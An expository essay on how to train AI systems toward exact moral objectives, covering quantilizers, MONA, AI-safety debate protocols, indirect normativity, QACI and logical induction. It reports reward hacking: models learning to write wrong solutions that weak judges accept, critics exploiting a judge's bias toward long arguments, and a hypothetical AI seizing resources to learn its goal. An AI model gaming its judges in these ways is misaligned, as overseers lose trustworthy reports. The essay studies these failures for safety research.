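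With an ordinary forecast, a harm that the overseer fails to foresee never lowers the score, even after it has happened. For a consequentialist, this is a strange way to train a system, because the actual consequences are what matter morally, and they don't directly affect what the system learns. It is less strange for effects a thousand years away, which no training process could observe.

MONA removes the reward for exploiting the score over several steps, but a system can still learn to take single actions that merely look useful to the overseer. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough to judge, but even a single step towards a distant moral goal may be hard to judge.

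MONA also excludes good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have been unlikely to produce it. Giving up such moves in Go would bring no benefit, because the rules settle who has won. They proposed MONA for later systems whose reward hacking people may be unable to detect, not for the systems of early 2025.

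### Whether "good enough" is acceptable

All these methods give up some of the value that a maximising consequentialist wants. A quantilizer cannot choose an act that is absent from its trusted distribution, even if that act would save millions of lives. *Satisficing* consequentialism, which Michael Slote defended in the 1980s, seems more compatible with these methods, because it holds that an act is right if its consequences are good enough, even if another act would have been better.

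MIRI describes quantilizing as a formal version of satisficing, but a quantilizer's protection comes from choosing at random from a trusted distribution, which satisficing does not require. A quantilizer also chooses by rank, so if even the best 1 per cent of acts in D fall below the moral threshold, it will still choose one of them. A satisficer does apply a threshold, but only to a score it can compute. In the example with a million plans, a system that accepts any plan scoring above 90 may accept a disaster that scores 101. It might also build a maximiser, as MIRI notes, since that can be an effective way to reach a threshold.

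A maximising consequentialist can accept a quantilizer too. If she knows that the score badly overrates a few plans but not which ones, the top-scoring plan no longer has the highest expected value. Quantilizing with q = 0.001 has an expected value of 98, compared with −100 for picking the top plan, so she has no reason to lower her standard of rightness.

Both kinds of consequentialist need a trustworthy distribution, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where to get one. Human behaviour is the obvious candidate, but if one in 1,000 ordinary decisions does serious harm, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do serious harm in one in ten of its decisions. Under some moral objectives, the share of harmful ordinary decisions may be far higher than one in 1,000. A utilitarian who counts the suffering of farmed animals, for example, may think that a large share of everyday purchases do serious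 harm. Methods that keep a system close to ordinary human behaviour would then preserve the behaviour she wants to change.

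## Checking an expensive verdict through structured argument

Restraining the optimiser does not make the score more accurate. Designers could instead look for a way to get the exact verdict without doing the whole calculation themselves. A beginner at Go cannot tell whether a champion's move was good, but can watch two champions play on from it and count the score at the end. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a similar way to train AI systems, in which two strong systems argue over a question and a much weaker judge decides which of them won.

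### How a debate works

Both systems see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system for winning. After training, designers can use a system's answer without running the debate.

In one example, two systems debate where a traveller should go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first then says that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge reads nothing about beaches or the weather, because each system makes only the point most likely to win. If ten statements were plausible at every turn, a debate of six statements could go a million ways, and the judge would read only one of them. The method relies on the empirical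 assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

To see how much debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time. Alone, this judge can answer questions in P. If one system can offer a proof, the judge can also answer questions in NP. If a second system can reply, the judge can answer questions of the form "Is there a statement that no reply defeats?" Each further statement adds a level of the polynomial hierarchy. When the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can answer every question in PSPACE.

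The proof uses a standard theorem that every problem in PSPACE is equivalent to a game of polynomial length, in which two players take turns and a fast program determines the winner from their moves. The first player can force a win exactly when the answer is "yes". So if both debaters play perfectly, the judge can learn the answer by running the program once to see who won.

### Halving the route to a better state

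Utilitarian plan checking asks whether the agent could have reached a better state. In Lindner and colleagues' model this is a PSPACE problem, so debate can in principle handle it. Suppose a plan ends in a state worth 4, and the world has 20 yes-or-no variables that only the agent's actions change, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states. One system, the proposer, claims the agent could have reached a state worth 6, and the other, the challenger, denies it.

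The shortest route to the better state never visits a state twice, so it has at most 1,048,575 actions. A judge with little time can't read a route that long, but can settle the dispute as follows:

1. The proposer describes the better state, and the judge adds up its utilities to confirm that it is worth 6.
2. The proposer names the state halfway along the route.
3. The challenger picks the half of the route that it disputes.
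4. The proposer names the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process until the disputed part is a single action.
5. The judge checks whether that action really leads from one state to the next.

Each round halves the disputed part, so 20 rounds are enough. (If the route is shorter, the proposer can fill it out with steps in which nothing happens.)

If the route exists, the proposer can name its real midpoints and win. If it doesn't exist, at least one half is impossible whatever midpoint the proposer names, because two possible halves would make a possible route. The challenger picks an impossible half every time, and the proposer ends up defending an action that doesn't work. With 1,000 variables, the number of states has 302 digits, but about 1,000 rounds would be enough.

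Designers don't need this particular debate for training, because they can score a plan by the goodness of its final state. But the same method works when the score takes too long to compute. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about how many primes lie below a large number, in which the proposer splits the total into two parts and the challenger disputes one. Designers could treat a sum of future welfare the same way. Suppose the proposer claims that an act leads to 5 million units of welfare over 1,048,576 steps, then describes the world at the midpoint and gives a total for each half. The judge checks that the totals add up to 5 million, and the challenger disputes one half. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after 20 rounds the judge has to calculate the welfare at only one step.

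A debate about do-no-harm can be shorter. When the care robot gives a patient two harmful doses, a challenger only has to name those doses, and the judge reruns the plan once without them. The challenger still has to find the right set of actions, which may be intractable.

The halving method also fails when chance affects each step. A dishonest proposer could describe a future in which 20 fair coins all land heads. Each toss would look plausible to the judge, although the whole sequence has a probability of about one in a million.

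### Debaters with limited computing power

The PSPACE theorem assumes perfect play. In a world with 1,000 variables, an honest proposer might need to know a route with more steps than any computer could work out, and an honest challenger would need to know which half of a proposed route is impossible. If honest systems can't do this, a dishonest opponent may win.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates that an honest system can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, the proposer writes out the whole calculation, the challenger disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step. The proposer does little more work than solving the problem would take, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the calculation.

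Another version allows for steps on which people disagree. For example, a review of whether caffeine helps students learn has to leave out badly flawed studies. The proposer states the probability that a person would call a given study flawed, say 3/4. If the challenger objects, a group of people rate the study, and the proposer wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 3/4. To prevent the trick with the coins, the two systems also generate random numbers jointly, so neither can choose how a chance event turns out.

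These guarantees hold only if the calculation has polynomial rather than exponential length and people could check all of it given enough time. When people's judgements vary, the result must also not be too sensitive to them. If a small change in those judgements can change the probability of the final answer by up to K times as much, the number of judgements the protocol needs grows with K², and K can be as large as the number of steps. With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, although a tighter analysis might greatly reduce this.

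Doubly-efficient debate therefore suits moral calculations that are long but tractable, such as adding up welfare over a million simulated steps. It probably doesn't suit exact inference in an arbitrary Bayesian network, because nobody knows a general way to write a checkable argument of polynomial length for the answer.

### Errors that neither side can find

Debates that repeatedly divide a claim into smaller ones avoid writing out the whole calculation, but they have a weakness that the researcher Beth Barnes described in 2020 as the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A dishonest proposer claims that the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows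 both systems that the number isn't prime, so the challenger can tell that at least one of the claims about ranges is false. To find out which, it would have to factorise the number, and a widely used form of encryption is secure only if that is infeasible.

A dishonest proposer could defend a dangerous policy in much the same way, by dividing the next thousand years into decades and claiming that no decade contains a disaster. The proposer and the challenger might both have good statistical reasons to expect a disaster at some point, but the challenger would lose if it couldn't name the decade.

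In *prover-estimator debate*, the challenger no longer has to find the error. One system, the prover, divides the claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim, and a human judges the last one. The prover gains or loses in proportion to the size of the estimator's error, depending on whether it got the direction right.

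Suppose that exactly one of ten claims is false and neither system can identify it. The estimator gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim at random and challenges the estimate as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten. Its average gain is zero, so it does not benefit from hiding the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover, there is an estimator with comparable computing power against which the prover gains nothing on average by giving false answers. The estimator's computing power stays comparable only if the prover divides each claim into a few parts. With q parts, the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The proof gives no practical way to build the estimator because the construction uses the true answers, so designers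 would have to hope that training finds it.

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors about the smaller claims have a small effect on the conclusion. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, up to a sixth of all the studies could turn out to be worthless without changing the majority verdict. A proof with 1,000 steps is much less stable. An estimator could give every step a 99.9 per cent chance of being right while maintaining that exactly one of them is wrong, in which case the proof fails. The protocol can't distinguish this from a proof with a real hidden error, so it rejects both. (An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. The version of July 2026 corrects this.)

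The number ρ measures stability. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. In the drug example, ρ is 4. The number of debates needed to produce a useful training signal grows roughly like ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. With ρ = 4 and ten rounds, ρᵈ is about a million.

Only some moral verdicts would be stable. A judgement that a health programme does good because it helps people in most of a thousand villages could still hold despite mistakes about a few of them. But a mistake about even one year would overturn a judgement that a policy is safe because none of the next thousand years contains a catastrophe. The protocol would therefore tend to reject true arguments about the outcomes that matter most to many consequentialists.

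The guarantee is also average-case, over a fixed distribution of questions, and a system in training would change that distribution by writing new plans.

### Iterated amplification

In 2018, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a related method called *iterated amplification*, which uses one system and no opponent. A person who can't answer a question breaks it into smaller ones, asks the current system to answer them, and combines the answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes it more helpful with harder questions. In theory, amplification can also handle every problem in PSPACE.

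Irving and colleagues point out that debate can be much shorter than amplification. To find the best of 1,024 options with a judge who can compare any two, a debate needs two statements. One system names an option, and the other names a better one if it can. Amplification needs ten levels of questions, each comparing the best options from two smaller groups. It also relies on a person to think of the right smaller questions, whereas in a debate a trained opponent looks for the flaw. Obfuscated arguments are still a problem for amplification, because the person may break a question into parts that the system can't answer. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explores another design with a single system, in which a verifier questions a prover and consults human judgement only a limited number of times.

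### Experiments with people and models as judges

In 2018 Irving and colleagues tested a simple debate about handwritten digits. A classifier that saw six random pixels of an image identified 59.4 per cent of the digits. When two programs argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal, the program with the right answer won on 88.9 per cent of the images.

More recent experiments use arguments in ordinary language. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked people whether claims about COVID-19 were true, before and after two copies of the language model GPT-4o debated them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 people and several language models on questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half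 of the people began with a false belief about the topic. Both teams compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for one side, whether or not that side was right.

| Study | Judges | Procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | People | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
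| Carro and colleagues | People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | People, weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate helped people in both studies, but a single adviser did not. The effect on models varied, although the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. In the COVID-19 study, models that imitated particular people were right 78.5 per cent of the time after a debate, more often than the people themselves.

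An accuracy of 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Training can still work with such a judge if the errors are random, because honest answers win more often than false ones over many debates. Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because a system can learn the pattern. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found that manipulative rhetoric moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

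In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. Adding a critic improved the verdicts for three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. It made no clear difference for the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Replies after the first critique added no measurable benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

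These studies measured the judge's accuracy without training the debaters to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters to win on mathematics problems with known answers. A weaker, fixed model judged the solutions. Without a critic, the model in training learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed a little under half of the gap in peak accuracy between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

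The critic learned to exploit the judge as well. When Kenton and colleagues set no length limit, its critiques grew much longer, and the judge sided with them against almost every solution, right or wrong, because it favoured long arguments. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors.

### Debate about a formal objective

Debate gives a reason to doubt the step from premises 1 and 2 to line 3, the claim that designers have to train on an approximation. Suppose the designers can't carry out a long moral calculation for every output, but the systems they train can. In a doubly-efficient debate with a reliable judge, a proposer does best by stating the exact value. The reward then favours the exact objective, although the judge has checked only one step of the calculation. If "compute" includes scoring by debate, premise 1 would be false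 for this objective.

A formal objective also makes judging easier than it was in most of these experiments. Once a dispute is narrowed to one step, an ordinary program can apply the utility function and check the arithmetic, and long or confident arguments have no effect on it. But people or trained models would still have to judge the inputs, such as whether a simulated step matches what would really happen, or how much welfare a patient in a given condition has.

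Mistakes in judging single steps would turn the verdict back into a proxy, and a system might be able to exploit them even if the judge's average accuracy were high. Suppose a judge is right about 99.9 per cent of single steps. A dishonest proposer could write a calculation with a million steps in which the only false one is of a kind that the judge wrongly accepts. The challenger would then lose even after finding the false step and pointing to it. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts, because people don't have time to judge every debate, but that model would make its own mistakes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether their guarantees can hold when the judge is wrong about a certain set of questions.

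Using several judges may help if they make different mistakes. But Carro and colleagues found that when panels of similar judges discussed their verdicts, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one. In more diverse panels, a minority with the wrong answer gave way more often.

Debate can't supply missing evidence, however good the judge is. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Systems debating a malaria donation's effects over the next thousand years would be in a similar position, because of the cluelessness that Greaves describes. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a system that admits ignorance and justifies the admission. An honest debate about the donation might therefore end with both systems agreeing that the evidence doesn't settle whether its effects are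 good overall. That could well be the right answer, but it doesn't give the learning algorithm a number. If the designers insisted on one, the systems would learn to argue for whatever number the judge found most plausible.

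## Keeping a criterion that nobody computes

Restrained optimisers and debates both rest on premise 2, that training needs a computable score. Some defenders of formal objectives reject this premise because they think a moral criterion can guide an agent that never computes it. Designers would then not have to replace the criterion with an approximation. Moral philosophers gave this reply long before anyone tried to train an AI system.

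### Criteria and procedures in ethics

Nineteenth-century critics of utilitarianism complained that nobody has time to work out the consequences of an act before doing it. John Stuart Mill replied in 1861 with the example of the *Nautical Almanack*, a book of tables that give the future positions of the sun, moon and stars. Navigation depends on astronomy, but sailors carry the finished tables instead of doing the calculations at sea. Mill thought people similarly go through life with rules about lying and theft, drawn from long experience of what such acts lead to.

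In *Act-utilitarianism*, Bales (1971) turned this into a general defence, arguing that such critics confuse the criterion of rightness with a decision procedure. If calculating is slow or makes people act worse, that is an objection only to the procedure. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* describes the simplest form of act-consequentialism as combining the two, with people choosing by calculating expected values. Bales's distinction lets a consequentialist keep the criterion and drop the calculations.

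In *Act utilitarianism*, Eggleston (2014) calls the resulting view indirect utilitarianism and associates it with R. M. Hare and Peter Railton. Hare described two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles such as keeping promises. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and to settle conflicts between them. An "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no bias would need only the critical level, but ordinary people need both.

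Railton's *sophisticated consequentialist* need not calculate in daily life. Railton gives the example of Juan, who travels to see his wife although the fare would do more good if he gave it to charity. Juan acts out of love, but he would change his way of life if he came to think it morally indefensible.

J. J. C. Smart objected in 1956 to utilitarians who treat the rules themselves as the criterion. Suppose that following a rule has the best results in 99 cases out of 100, and someone knows that she faces the remaining case. Smart thought it would be "rule worship" to follow the rule anyway. Indirect utilitarians can agree that breaking the rule would be right, but they recommend following it because people are bad at recognising exceptions. Someone who spots every real exception but mistakes five of the 99 ordinary cases for exceptions makes five mistakes per hundred cases, while someone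 who always follows the rule makes one.

In 2020 David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen applied similar reasoning to agents who are clueless about long-run effects, arguing that such agents can rationally decide by a heuristic that simplifies or ignores those effects. This makes it reasonable for a donor to judge a charity by its foreseeable results, but it doesn't show that her choices are the best by the criterion.

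### How an agent could notice that its rules have drifted

People can sometimes check a moral rule against the criterion it is meant to serve, much as a sailor can check an almanack against the stars. Suppose an ambulance service always sends the nearest free crew because that rule once saved the most lives. Traffic and the population then change. The managers can't compute the total welfare that the rule produces, but they can apply the criterion directly to a small sample of 200 past calls by working out who would probably have lived under a different rule.

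Nobody can measure the effects of an agent's rules over a thousand years, but the agent can still check the rules for consistency. If they rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, they cannot match any criterion that gives each option a number. The agent can also compare two sets of rules that people developed independently. If the sets disagree, at least one is wrong. The first check misses any error that leaves the rules consistent, and the second misses any error that both sets share.

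Juan's readiness to change his life therefore protects him only if he can form reasonable beliefs about whether that life is defensible. If he had no idea what his criterion implied, it would not affect what he did. Likewise, an objective that nobody computes can guide an AI system only if the system can form beliefs about it.

### Defining an objective by a process nobody runs

Mathematicians often have good beliefs about numbers they will never compute. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) gives the example of the number of primes below 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰. Nobody could ever count them, but the prime number theorem implies that about one in 8.8 × 10²⁹ whole numbers in that range is prime, and this estimate is extremely accurate. However, nobody can do better than guess whether the number of primes is odd or even. Several plans for AI define the right values as the output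 of an enormous calculation, in the hope that answering the important questions about that output is more like estimating the number of primes than guessing whether it is odd.

Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an early plan of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls choosing box B Fred's *volition*, because Fred would choose it if he knew the facts. Humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* is what people would want if they knew more, had better judgement and had matured together into the people they hope to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

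Yudkowsky doesn't expect anyone to calculate this exactly. He says that an extrapolated wish has *spread* when it is unpredictable because of randomness, missing facts or an intractable calculation. It has *muddle* when it contradicts itself, and *distance* when it would be hard to explain to the person as they are now. All three should reduce a wish's influence, and they should weaken a demand for action more than a veto. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. When there is too much spread and muddle, a young AI should put the problem aside and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

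These rules make the system more cautious where its estimates are poor. But coherent extrapolated volition is not a formal objective, because Yudkowsky describes the method of extrapolation only as "something complicated".

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) tried to fill that gap. *Indirect normativity*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means specifying a way to work out the right values instead of specifying the values themselves. Christiano's definition begins with data from scans of a person's brain. It specifies a brute-force search for a mathematical model of the person that explains the data, then places that model in an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power. The simulated person can create a pleasant place to work, bring in colleagues and think for as long as necessary. The process eventually outputs a number, which the AI tries to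 make as high as possible. The simulated people can model the AI, so they can make the number depend on what it does.

Nobody ever runs this process. In the discussion of Christiano's post *formalizing value extrapolation*, one participant points out that the AI only has to reason about the likely output. In Christiano's own example, an AI that can reason as well as we can will realise that the simulated people would probably object to torture, even though it can't compute what they would decide. Christiano claimed that the proposal was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible results, but he did not consider it an adequate solution.

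Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a world as how good the article's author would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. An AI should then choose the action with the highest expected value. It should therefore reject a plan that the author would probably approve of after such reflection if there is a large enough risk that the author would strongly condemn it.

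### QACI step by step

QACI, the scheme that Leake and Persson formalised, does without a brain scan. It relies on a computer file, which is easier to identify mathematically than a person. In the version that Leake and Persson describe, the definition works roughly as follows:

1. The designers store a file containing a question on a computer before they launch the AI.
2. A formula covers every possible universe that a program could generate, with more weight on simpler ones.
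3. Within each universe, the formula locates the file by means of pairs of programs. One separates the file from the rest of the world, and the other puts them back together. Simple, fast programs get more weight.
4. The formula replaces the question with a different one of the same length and follows what would have happened next.
5. It finds the person's answer in that imagined future, using a long signature that marks the answer.
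6. The new question asks for a good way of scoring the AI's possible actions. The formula treats the answer as a piece of mathematics and evaluates it.
7. The formula combines the resulting scores from all the universes and locations, and the AI chooses an action that it expects to score well.

The person's answer can refer to answers to further imagined questions, so a chain of short sessions can add up to a long period of reflection.

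An earlier version, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, describes the result as "highly uncomputable". The formula weights possibilities by their Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces an object), which no algorithm can compute for every object. The author is still hopeful that a powerful AI could make useful guesses about which actions the formula would favour, because even a human can make some.

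QACI could also fail if its formula were computed exactly. Most ways of locating the file in a possible universe will return nonsense, and the designers hope that the nonsense cancels out. Suppose the correct locations have 5 per cent of the total weight and score action A at 0.9 and action B at 0.2. If the other 95 per cent give random scores that average 0.5, A correctly comes out ahead, with 0.52 overall to B's 0.485. But according to the sketch, hostile intelligences somewhere in these universes might produce their own simple, coherent answers. If they control 10 of those 95 percentage points and score A at 0 and B at 1, A falls to 0.47 and B rises to 0.535. The signature and the weighting of locations are partly meant to prevent this. If these safeguards fail, a better approximation will make the AI more likely to choose B.

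### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

The sketch proposes to approximate QACI with something like *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why ordinary probability theory can't do this. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, because a mathematical truth follows from any statement. The laws of probability require a conclusion to be at least as probable as what it follows from, so even someone who hasn't calculated the digit would have to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

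Garrabrant and colleagues compare a reasoner's probabilities to prices in a market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30 per cent. A separate process slowly proves theorems, and the market updates its prices. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if, roughly, no trader with a polynomial-time strategy and a limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits.

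Suppose the market keeps charging 30 cents for shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7", for later and later digits. A trader who sold one share of each would receive 30 cents a share and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents a share. Her profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor can't keep making this mistake. Its price has to approach 10 cents, unless some fast method can predict the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets their criterion and prove that logical inductors learn many patterns long before they could verify individual cases.

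Logical induction shows that a computable method can form sensible beliefs about calculations it hasn't finished. It is far from a way to run QACI, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their own algorithm impractical. The algorithm uses computing power inefficiently and does not select which questions to work on. Its guarantees apply in the limit or come with poor bounds on how long they take to hold. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor remains one however its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so the criterion guarantees nothing about the particular day on which an AI has to act.

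The market also learns from statements that it eventually settles. It can compare its prices for digits of π with the digits themselves, but nobody will ever finish the QACI calculation, so a belief about QACI's output has to rely on patterns from calculations that somebody has finished.

### Using a score as evidence

The original argument assumes that designers train a system on an approximation, which then replaces the exact objective. A defender of QACI wants the system to keep the exact objective and to treat any approximation as evidence about it. If the system then discovers that the approximation scores a plan too highly, it has a reason to choose a different plan, which it would not have if its goal were a high score.

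Suppose a system has to choose between a familiar plan that scores 12 and a strange plan that scores 40. It believes that the true values of such plans have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The errors in the scores are also normal, with a standard deviation of 2 for the familiar plan and 20 for the strange one. For a score S with error σ, the expected true value is

S × 10²/(10² + σ²)

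| Plan | Score | Standard deviation of error | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 12 | 2 | 11.5 |
| Strange | 40 | 20 | 8.0 |

A system that maximises expected true value picks the familiar plan over the higher-scoring strange one, because a score that high from such an unreliable source is probably mostly error.

The second system can also benefit from better information, because the strange plan might really be worth more than 11.5. If the system could learn the plan's exact value before choosing, its expected gain would be about 2 units, so it should do the calculation if that would use up less value than it expects to gain. A system that maximises the score would gain nothing from the calculation.

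This reasoning can stop the system from choosing a disaster in the example of the million plans, where ten disasters score 101 and every other plan has a correct score of at most 100. If the system knows that no plan can be worth more than 100, it will recognise a score of 101 as a mistake. It can search all million plans and still choose one worth nearly 100.

### The optimiser's curse

The discount works only if the system's beliefs about values and errors are roughly right. The option with the highest estimate tends to be worse than estimated. This effect is behind regressional Goodhart, and James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the *optimiser's curse* in 2006. They showed that an agent can avoid it by combining its estimates with a *prior*, its beliefs about the options before it sees the estimates. If the prior and the agent's assumptions about errors are correct, its expectations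 are right on average, however many options it searches.

Now suppose the prior is wrong. A system considers many strange plans, whose scores have errors with a standard deviation of 10. Its prior assigns the plans' true values a standard deviation of 10 as well, so it halves every score. The actual standard deviation of the true values is only 2.

| Strange plans searched | Highest score, on average | Value the system expects | True value, on average |
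|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33.1 | 16.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 49.6 | 24.8 | 1.9 |

The system will usually choose a strange plan worth between 1 and 2 over a familiar plan that is certain to be worth 10. A larger search makes it more confident in this mistake. With the correct prior, it would have valued the best strange plan at 1.3 or 1.9 and chosen the familiar one.

So premise 4, that strong optimisation exploits errors, applies to beliefs as well as to scores. The system maximises an expected value computed from its prior, so its search will favour plans that a mistaken prior overrates. Still, the system has a reason to look for the mistake. If it could compute the exact values of 100 representative plans, it would find that their standard deviation was close to 2 and could correct the prior. A formal objective makes this possible in cases small enough to calculate. It helps much less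 if the plans that matter are too large to calculate and differ systematically from the small ones.

### What counts as a good guess

Suppose two systems agree about every calculation anyone has finished, but disagree about what Christiano's simulated person would decide about insect suffering. Designers can't tell which system has the better approximation unless they have a standard for judging beliefs about unfinished calculations. Critics suspect that finding this standard would be as hard as specifying the right values in some other way.

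Defenders can reply that the system needs no separate definition of a good approximation, because it maximises expected value given its own uncertainty. But that uncertainty depends on the prior and the methods of reasoning that its designers gave it. Logical induction doesn't settle the choice, because two logical inductors can start with very different beliefs and take an impractically long time to converge. Many reasonable priors may lead the system to conclude that the simulated person would condemn torture. They are much less likely to lead it to the same conclusion about which of two well-meant policies is better over a thousand years, so the plan seems more promising for avoiding obvious wrongs than for finding the best act.

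A system may also be unable to connect a formal definition with anything it knows. A participant in the discussion of *formalizing value extrapolation* imagines replacing the brain data in Christiano's definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the data. The definition would then include a brute-force search for the data. It would give every act the same value as before, and people who knew where the hash came from could still tell that torture was probably bad. But an AI that had only the definition could not infer this. Christiano suggests that the AI could use people's models of one another, or ask people. The participant replies that the AI may need a usable model of a person before it can do either.

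QACI's designers intend to give the AI a full explanation of the plan and large parts of the internet, which should make the connection easier. Christiano later worked on a different kind of definition, based on what people in realistic futures would say they wanted, partly because he thought an AI might be unable to reason about his 2012 definition.

A system may also do harm while trying to learn more about its objective. The system with the strange plan would give up as much as 2 units for an exact calculation. If the objective governs the whole future, better information about it could be worth almost any amount of computing power, and another participant worries that the AI "might eat the universe" to get it. A defender can reply that an AI clever enough to take over the world could also work out that it should do so without destroying anything of value. That is plausible if the AI already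 understands the objective fairly well, but in the discussion of *The formal goal is a pointer*, a critic asks what would prevent a catastrophic mistake before then. One answer is Yudkowsky's rule that a young AI should stop instead of guessing, though designers would have to decide how much uncertainty is too much.

Even if designers solved all these problems, they would still have to build a system with the right goal. No one knows how to do that with current training methods, which need a score for each output. Designers could train a model to predict the objective in cases where they can compute it, but if they then used its predictions to train another system, those predictions would again be a proxy. A defender of QACI in the same discussion admits to having no idea how its designers plan to train the AI.

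People sometimes pursue goals that they can define only indirectly. An executor may try to do what a dead friend would have wanted, and may change her mind when she finds an old letter. This suggests that a mind can have such a goal, although it doesn't show which training scores would produce one in a neural network. A system that pursued only high ratings from the predictor could get the same scores in training as one that pursued the objective those ratings estimate.

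## Whether an exact objective would make inner alignment easier

Two systems can earn identical scores throughout training while pursuing different goals, so even a perfect objective does not guarantee a system that pursues it. An exact objective might still make it easier to build one that does. Some of the possible benefits require computing the objective, while others require only defining it.

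### What an exact objective offers

Suppose designers train a chatbot to be helpful and it learns to flatter people. Because "helpful" is vague, the designers may disagree about whether the raters rewarded flattery or the chatbot learned a goal that the raters never encouraged. If the objective were an exact function, there would be a fact about whether the system's goal differed from it, even if nobody could discover that fact.

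Designers usually need the objective's values to test a system's choices, but comparing two plans can be much easier than evaluating either. If two plans lead to exactly the same future, except that one gives a patient an extra day of pain, a function that adds up welfare ranks the other plan higher, and nobody has to calculate the totals. Designers could test a system on thousands of such pairs, or try to prove that it never picks the worse plan. They would learn little from these tests about how the system chooses between plans that differ in many ways, and those are the choices that make moral objectives hard to compute.

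A correct score also has no errors for a system to exploit. This benefit requires a true value for every output the designers score. If the exact score takes too much computation for that, the designers have to use a reward model with exploitable errors again. *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* warns that the result could be catastrophic even if the system has no misaligned goal of its own.

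| Benefit | What designers need |
|---|---|
| A clear standard for what counts as a deviation | The definition |
| Proofs about a system's goal or choices | The definition, and a way to reason about it |
| Tests of a system's choices | True values or comparisons in the test cases |
| No reward for exploiting errors | A true value for every output scored in training |

### Why training may favour cheap goals

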